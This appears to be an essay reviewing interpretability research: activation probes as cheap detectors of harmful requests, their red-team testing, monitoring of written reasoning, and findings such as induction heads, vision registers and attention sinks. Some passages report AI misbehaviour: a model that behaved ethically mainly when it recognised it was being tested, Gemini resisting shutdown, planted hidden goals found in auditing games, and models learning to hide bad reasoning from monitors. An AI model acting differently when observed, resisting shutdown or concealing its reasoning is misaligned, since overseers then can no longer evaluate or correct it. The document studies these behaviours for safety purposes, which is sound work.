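The ordinary probes in these studies worked well enough to be useful on their own. They also require little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations they read while processing a request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe research behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models instructed to classify the same requests.

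The overall error also covers kinds of request not shown in the table, and it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Detector | False alarms, short coding requests | Missed attacks, short requests | Missed attacks, long requests | Missed attacks, long conversations | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
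| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues claim in a caption that their new probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The chosen probe's overall error was slightly higher than that of Flash and Pro, so "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is fairer. The result is still impressive at such a low cost.

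The simple probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed nearly every attack in long requests. A long patient record shows the problem with averaging. Suppose the record has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 mention an emergency and score +10 each, while the rest score −1. The average is

(20 × 10 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.978,

which is almost the same as the −1 for a record with no emergency. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would be +10, which no detector could miss. But a longer record also gives that method more chances to raise a false alarm. If a record has 1,000 separate stretches of ten tokens, and each has one chance in 1,000 of scoring high by accident, then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of harmless records will trigger the detector.

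Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in long requests but also flagged 44% of ordinary long requests. The probe they chose flagged only 1.2% of these. It takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. They trained it only on short examples. Training an older design on long examples worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

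When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong flags. If one short request in 10,000 were an attack, the chosen probe would flag about 77 harmless requests for every attack it caught. Refusing them all would annoy many users, so a second check makes more sense. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the requests with uncertain scores to Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

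Anthropic built a similar system to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with separate language models fine-tuned to classify whole exchanges. Sceptics ask for roughly this comparison, because a fine-tuned classifier is the ordinary solution. The researchers set every detector to refuse the same share of harmless chats. The probe did better than a classifier a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one made from Haiku itself, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

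The researchers estimate that a probe of this kind on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Haiku, and the final score is a weighted average of both. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation.

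In a 2025 study of monitors that need little compute, Anthropic warned against taking a detector's good test scores at face value before people have actively tried to defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to defeat their new system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 weaknesses on average, with a 48% chance of one or none, so the testing doesn't show that the new system is harder to defeat. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic, 0.050% against 0.036%. Its clear advantage is that it needs about an eighth as much compute.

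### Whether a probe is an explanation

These detectors read a model's internals without explaining what the model does. Anthropic trained its probe on the outputs of a classifier that reads text, so the probe's standard of harm came from outside the model it monitors. At Google, one of the best probe designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Late in the search, the programs began to contain baffling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Still, nobody needed to understand the design for it to perform about as well as the one that Kramár and colleagues chose.

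*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists probing separately from mechanistic methods. It also urges researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. Like Woodward's barometer, a probe can give a reliable warning without identifying the cause.

Someone who doubts the value of tracing circuits can therefore accept these detectors' results. The results support using activations, which the practical view also favours, but they don't show whether mechanistic explanations help. An explanation might still make a detector more reliable. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a method based on verified causal variables remained more reliable than a probe when the prompts changed. Neither Google nor Anthropic tested a detector of that kind in its study.

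Both companies also had an easier problem than the hospital, because they were looking for dangerous requests, which experts can recognise and label. Labels are harder to get when the model itself fails and its answers look fine.

### A model that recognised its tests

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model had become much better at recognising tests. It chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so its measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The rate rose to roughly 8% when a direction representing this recognition was subtracted from the model's activations as it ran. Both figures come from Google DeepMind's account.

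The intervention did not repair anything, but it gave Anthropic a good reason for closer testing.

Ordinary methods could not easily have done what steering did. A prompt that insists the situation is real may make a model more likely to treat it as a test. Developers can write more realistic tests, but they cannot simply generate them with a language model, because the model being tested can recognise such text. They could also have fine-tuned the model to stop reacting to tests, but that would have produced a different model from the one they planned to release, and it might have taught the model only to stop mentioning tests. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and researchers can switch it off afterwards. The DeepMind team could not think of an alternative that it expected to work better. SAEs did not outperform the simpler steering direction here either.

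The 8% is harder to interpret because, like other causal claims in system cards, it depends on whether the intervention changed only what the researchers meant to change. A random control can show whether any change of that size makes the model misbehave. But it can't rule out that the chosen direction is also connected with misalignment, in which case subtracting it might cause bad behaviour even in a model that had no suspicions. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely but important to check. Researchers could check by applying the same change in situations the model already takes to be real. If misbehaviour rises there too, the change does more than remove suspicion.

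The direction might also represent fictional scenarios in general rather than tests in particular. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%. The 8% also isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users, because the test scenarios were contrived. Even without an exact rate, Anthropic learned that it shouldn't rely on the 0%.

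### Searching for a flaw that nobody has named

Anthropic's researchers knew they were looking for awareness of tests. Auditing games are meant to test whether people can find a flaw without being told what it is. In the 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined the model with the planted goal, and three found the goal. Those three had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the result can't show which kind of access made the difference.

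Some of the successful teams used SAEs, but searching the training data also worked well, so less of the success can be credited to SAEs. Tests of tools on Gemma's ordinary errors also showed that success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

Kenny Peng and others argued in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This would explain why SAE probes did so poorly at recognising harmful requests, which the researchers could already describe and collect examples of.

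Both probing studies give some support to Peng's argument. Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected this and similar flaws before training any of the probes in their comparison. The SAE may therefore have contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent score out of distribution, even though the ordinary probe outperformed it.

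Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that responded to full stops separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They concluded that this baseline could have revealed the same flaw.

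That conclusion is correct but limited, because Smith and colleagues already knew what to look for when they examined the baseline. They say that without the SAE they might not have noticed the question marks unless they had read through the data. A fairer test would give two teams the same unfamiliar datasets, one team with an SAE and the other with ordinary probes, and count the flaws each team found in a day.

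An SAE can also help when the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it often disagreed with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the dataset's label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature did better than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset's labels. The SAE had learned the feature without any labels, so errors in the labels did not affect its training. Over all the sentences, however, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate. The researchers had also come to suspect many of the same labels by using an ordinary probe.

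The hospital's researcher could use an SAE in this way at the start of the project. A list of the features that differ most between missed and caught emergencies might include one related to where the complaint appears in the message. Moving the complaint to the first line would then test whether position matters, without anyone having to trust the feature's label.

### Reading what the model writes

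Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of trouble. This requires no probe, labelled activations or access to the weights, and it gives a reason along with the warning. If the hospital's model writes that the patient seems to want an appointment, a nurse can see that it has overlooked the chest pain in the last line. Reading the reasoning was enough for the DeepMind team to work out why Gemini resisted being shut down.

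Written reasoning can also leave out what matters. In the hiring study, it did not reveal the models' racial bias. Training a model to stop showing signs of bad behaviour in its reasoning can make this worse, because the model may only learn to hide the signs.

The two kinds of detector differ in cost and timing. A second model must process all the reasoning it checks, which is expensive for a company with heavy traffic but costs little for a hospital with a few hundred messages a day. A probe on the user's request can flag a problem before the model writes anything. This matters if the model is about to take an irreversible action, but much less if a nurse will read the result in an hour.

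Neither Google's study nor Anthropic's compares probes with a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Using both may work best, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same failures. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of failures and the probe misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of failures escape both (0.2 × 0.3). If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 20% still escape, and the probe adds only false alarms. Researchers could measure the overlap by collecting failures whose written reasoning looks innocent and counting how many the probe flags.

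## Whether earlier findings have helped later models

Developers have built new kinds of model since some interpretability findings were published, so we can now use those findings to test the long-term view. There is a good case that four findings published between 2021 and 2023 influenced these models. In each case we can read what the developers credit for the change, but this doesn't establish whether they would have made it anyway.

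### Induction heads and state-space models

Orgad and colleagues describe the discovery of induction heads as a direct influence on Mamba, a language model with no attention heads. Induction heads help a transformer copy from earlier text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" appears again, two attention heads together let the transformer predict "Potter". The first records at each position which token came just before. The second, the induction head, finds the position that followed the earlier "Harry" and copies the token there.

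Mamba is a state-space model. A transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state, and updates it with each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. But the model can't recover anything its state has lost.

Tri Dao, one of Mamba's two designers, had earlier helped lead the work on a state-space layer called H3. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) began by testing older state-space models on two small tasks. In the induction task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In associative recall, it sees letters paired with numbers and must give the number paired with one of the letters. They chose these tasks because researchers studying induction heads had argued that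 such skills account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

The table shows accuracy on both tasks and perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
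| Gated State Spaces (older state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. One part passes recent tokens along, another can hold a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by other signals from the input lets the model compare tokens. The first part does much the same job as the first head in the induction pair, but Fu and colleagues credit the two tasks and an older method called linear attention, not the heads.

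The research on induction heads therefore guided the design of H3 through the tasks. But results on those tasks imperfectly predict results on language. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on web text. When Fu and colleagues put two attention layers back into each model, perplexity fell to 19.6 for H3 and 19.8 for Gated State Spaces, so most of H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces disappeared.

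The link to Mamba is weaker. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, report that they drew on the induction task and on another called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and skip the filler between them. Their main change lets each token control how much it alters the state. In the simplest case,

new state = (1 − *g*) × old state + *g* × input,

where the model computes *g* afresh for each token. If the state is 5 and the input is 9, then *g* = 0 ignores the input and keeps the 5, while *g* = 1 forgets the past and stores the 9. Earlier state-space models in effect used the same *g* for every token, so they could not skip a word such as "um".

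Letting *g* vary raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. H3 reached only 57.0%, so selective copying revealed a serious weakness that the induction task, which H3 had solved, did not. Mamba also solved the induction task on texts of a million tokens after training on texts of 256, while no other model solved it beyond twice its training length.

Little of this depended on interpretability. Gu and Dao point out that the formula is the gate of older recurrent networks, which is where they got it. Associative recall appeared in 2016 and selective copying, under another name, in 2019, both before anyone had described induction heads. Other researchers had tried limited forms of the idea, but state-space models generally kept a fixed update because it ran faster. Mamba needed a new algorithm to make the flexible update fast on existing chips. Induction heads gave its designers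 a good test and a reason to take the flexible update seriously. Someone would probably have made the same change without knowing about induction heads, perhaps a little later.

### Image patches used as storage

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each as a token. Meta's DINOv2 was a strong model of this kind, but it did badly with LOST, a program that uses a model's features to find objects without labels. The older DINO had worked well with LOST. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the problem to about 2% of patch tokens, whose activations were roughly ten times as large as normal. These outliers were mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

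Darcet and colleagues used probes to examine what the outliers contained. A probe correctly identified a normal token's position in the image 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23%. Yet a single outlier was far better for classifying the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, a classifier was 79% accurate using an outlier and 17% accurate using a normal token. The researchers concluded that the model was storing information about the whole image in patches it didn't need. If so, spare tokens should give it somewhere else to store that information. They trained three kinds of model with four spare tokens, which they called registers, and the outliers disappeared.

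Registers have to be present during training, so *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of the outliers in order to repair finished models. In one version of OpenCLIP, the outliers appeared after the MLP block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were unusually active on them. Jiang and colleagues added a blank token to the input, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The outlier then formed on the blank token instead of in the image.

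The table gives the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object, on one standard set of photographs.

| Model and study | No registers | Trained with registers | Register added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, Darcet and colleagues | 11.7% | 27.1% | – |
| OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues | 38.8% | 37.1% | – |
| DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues | 35.3% | 55.4% | – |
| DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
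| OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues | 30.8% | – | 30.9% |

This is the clearest success of the four. The first explanation led to a correct new prediction and a repair. The second, more detailed explanation led to a repair that gave 90% of the first one's benefit in DINOv2 without retraining: (53.8 − 32.2) / (56.2 − 32.2) = 0.9. It also showed that the model depends on what it stores, because OpenCLIP's accuracy at naming images fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off without providing another place for the outliers.

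The successes have limits. Adding spare tokens removed OpenCLIP's outliers too, but the model got no better at finding objects, so outliers can't be the only reason a model does badly with LOST. Darcet and colleagues credit the idea of spare tokens to Memory Transformers, a 2020 method for language models, so a developer could have tried them on images without any diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier repair by fine-tuning, but they compare their own repair only with the original model and the one trained with registers.

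In another experiment, they did test an ordinary alternative. CLIP models can misclassify an object when someone has written a misleading word on it. Moving the outliers onto the writing, which destroys the local information there, cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. The ordinary alternative, painting over the writing in the image, cut it to 7.6%.

Registers have remained useful in later models. *DINOv3* (2025) compared them with two changes to the attention mechanism in a model with 7 billion weights. One change left some outliers in place, and the other removed the clear outliers but made activations larger in general.

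### Attention sinks

Suppose the hospital's model keeps one conversation open all day and, to save memory, stores only the latest thousand or so tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary models break down as soon as the first few tokens are discarded. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

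Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues explain that an attention head must divide its attention into shares that add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. Heads learn to put the surplus on the first tokens, which every later token can see. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks.

An invented example shows why removing them does so much damage. An attention head turns scores into shares of attention by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total. Suppose the first token scores 6 and ten others score 0. The first gets *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + 10), or about 97.6% of the attention, and each of the others gets 0.24%. Without the first token, each of the ten gets 10%, about forty times as much, although their scores are the same.

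The fix is to keep the first four tokens, which takes no training. Recomputing everything for the recent text at each step, an ordinary alternative, kept perplexity about as low but was up to 22 times slower. The explanation clearly led to a better fix within the same paper. But the fix only keeps the model stable, so the hospital's model would still have lost a symptom the patient mentioned in the morning, unless it was among the latest thousand tokens.

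Xiao and colleagues also suggested training future models with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Alibaba's Qwen team (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead reduced the sink by adding a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. The gate can turn a head down when its output isn't useful, which makes the sink less necessary. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba later used gated attention in its Qwen3-Next models.

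Qiu and colleagues say they wanted to know what gates, which have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, contribute by themselves. That is a different motive from acting on the diagnosis, though the change looks like a repair based on it. They compared more than thirty variants, mainly by perplexity and benchmark scores. In a model with 15 billion weights, the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding the same number of weights as extra attention heads lowered it only to 5.953, and a much smaller gate, with 1.6 million weights, lowered it to 5.792. Gates also made training more stable.

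The earlier diagnosis of attention sinks did not lead Qiu and colleagues to the gate, and a team that had never heard of sinks would have had good reason to adopt it. The diagnosis did help Qiu and colleagues understand one of the gate's effects, and they report that models without a sink also performed better on texts longer than those in training.

### Layers as memories

The earlier finding that led most directly to new methods is the 2021 account by Geva and others of MLP blocks as memories. ROME and later methods for editing facts built on it. Orgad and colleagues list several of these methods, including one for models that generate images from text. Without some theory of this kind, researchers would have had little reason to expect that changing one block could replace one fact.

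The theory inspired the method but was less helpful in guiding its use. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact did not show which layer to edit. The method may be more useful for deleting information than for correcting it, because a prompt can supply a new fact but can't remove an old one from the weights. Belinkov's *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* describes a way to remove personal details that a model has memorised. Researchers convert neurons in the MLP layers into scores for the words they promote, lower the scores of the sensitive words, and convert the result back into weights. This avoids further training, but it should be judged by whether the details return when someone asks in another format, as happened after some of the edits that Guo and colleagues tried.

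Editing is still mainly a research technique. Orgad and colleagues write that developers align models by fine-tuning them and choosing their data rather than by understanding their internals. Belinkov adds that interpretability has so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and that it takes a lot of work. A company whose model gives an outdated fact has easier options, such as adding the current fact to the prompt, and it will probably replace the model before long.

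Research on internals has also produced an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability findings with inspiring representation fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoReFT. LoReFT outperformed LoRA on AxBench, although some of the same people developed both LoReFT and the benchmark.

### What carries over to the next model

These findings were more general than an explanation of one error, yet parts of each failed to carry over.

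| Finding | What held in other models | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Mamba can also continue repeated patterns | It does so without attention heads |
| Outlier patches | Registers removed them from three families of model | Which sizes of model have them, and what they store |
| Neurons behind the outliers | The same search found them in several models | The neurons themselves |
| Attention sinks | Keeping the first tokens worked in Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia | One token was enough for the last three, but Llama-2 needed four |

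*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of Darcet and colleagues' work on more models. Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2, and only after a third of training, so someone who studied a small or early version would have missed them. In other families, Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in small models too, and OpenCLIP's base model was affected at least as badly as a much larger version.

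The account of what outliers store also failed in some designs. In DINOv2, outliers, unlike normal tokens, carry little information about position. But in PVT, which shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, a probe could read the position of every outlier and of only 38% of normal tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues say the origin of the outliers remains unclear, as Darcet and colleagues had admitted.

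The repair has held up better than the explanation. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, and found that its image classification accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher with registers at all four model sizes they tested. Jiang and colleagues warn that such small differences may come from separate training runs rather than from the registers.

How well a finding carries over may also depend on the type of network. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares how parts of GPT-2 and Mamba respond to particular words. The pattern was fairly consistent across sizes of GPT-2 but shifted with size in Mamba, so there is less reason than with GPT-2 to expect an explanation of a small model to hold for a large one. Mamba also needed longer contexts than a transformer before induction appeared, because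 its state builds up gradually.

A list of neurons, like a probe or an SAE, has to be remade for every model. But Jiang and colleagues' procedure for making one needs only a set of images, a rule for recognising outliers and a limit on which layers to search. They ran it again on the image encoder of a model that handles both pictures and text, and selected 100 neurons out of about 100,000. Similarly, the hospital can discard its researcher's finding about two attention heads along with the old model and still reuse the experiment that showed the position of the emergency mattered.

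### Explanations that nobody used

These cases are weak evidence of the value of a typical explanation, because people remember the findings that proved useful. Orgad and colleagues collect many successes but admit that they are a small fraction of the literature. If researchers had published 400 explanations in the same years and only these four had affected later models, the success rate would be 1%.

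The 2024 citation study by Marius Mosbach and others gives a less selective picture. Few of the citations it examined credited interpretability papers with a practical change, and Orgad and colleagues describe the influence it found as mostly conceptual. This is weak support for the claim that explanations regularly improve later models. The work may still have had an effect, because ideas can shape which experiments people try without being given as the reason for a design.

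Citations are also a rough measure of how much earlier findings influenced later models. Researchers write their introductions after they know the results, so a design found by trial and error can appear to follow from a principle. They may also stop citing an idea once it is widely known. And a citation count gives equal weight to different uses of earlier work. Fu and colleagues built a layer around the work on induction heads, while Qiu and colleagues used the work on attention sinks mostly to interpret a result.

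Even a success rate of 1% would be hard to judge without a comparison, since most findings about new architectures and training methods also go unused in later models. A fair test would take random samples of interpretability papers and training papers from the same year. People who had written none of the papers would then trace which findings from each sample were used in later models, and how much work each sample had required.

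The successes also differ from what supporters of long-term research usually describe. Only the finding about induction heads came from tracing a circuit. Darcet and colleagues began by measuring the size of activations, and Xiao and colleagues by looking at where attention went. The benefits also came quickly. Both of their papers contain the diagnosis and the repair, H3 appeared in the same year as the main study of induction heads, and ROME came a year after the account of layers as memories. So the record gives some support to the claim that understanding helps with later models, but little to the claim that the help takes a long time to arrive. It can't rule out slower benefits, because the oldest of the four findings is only about five years old.
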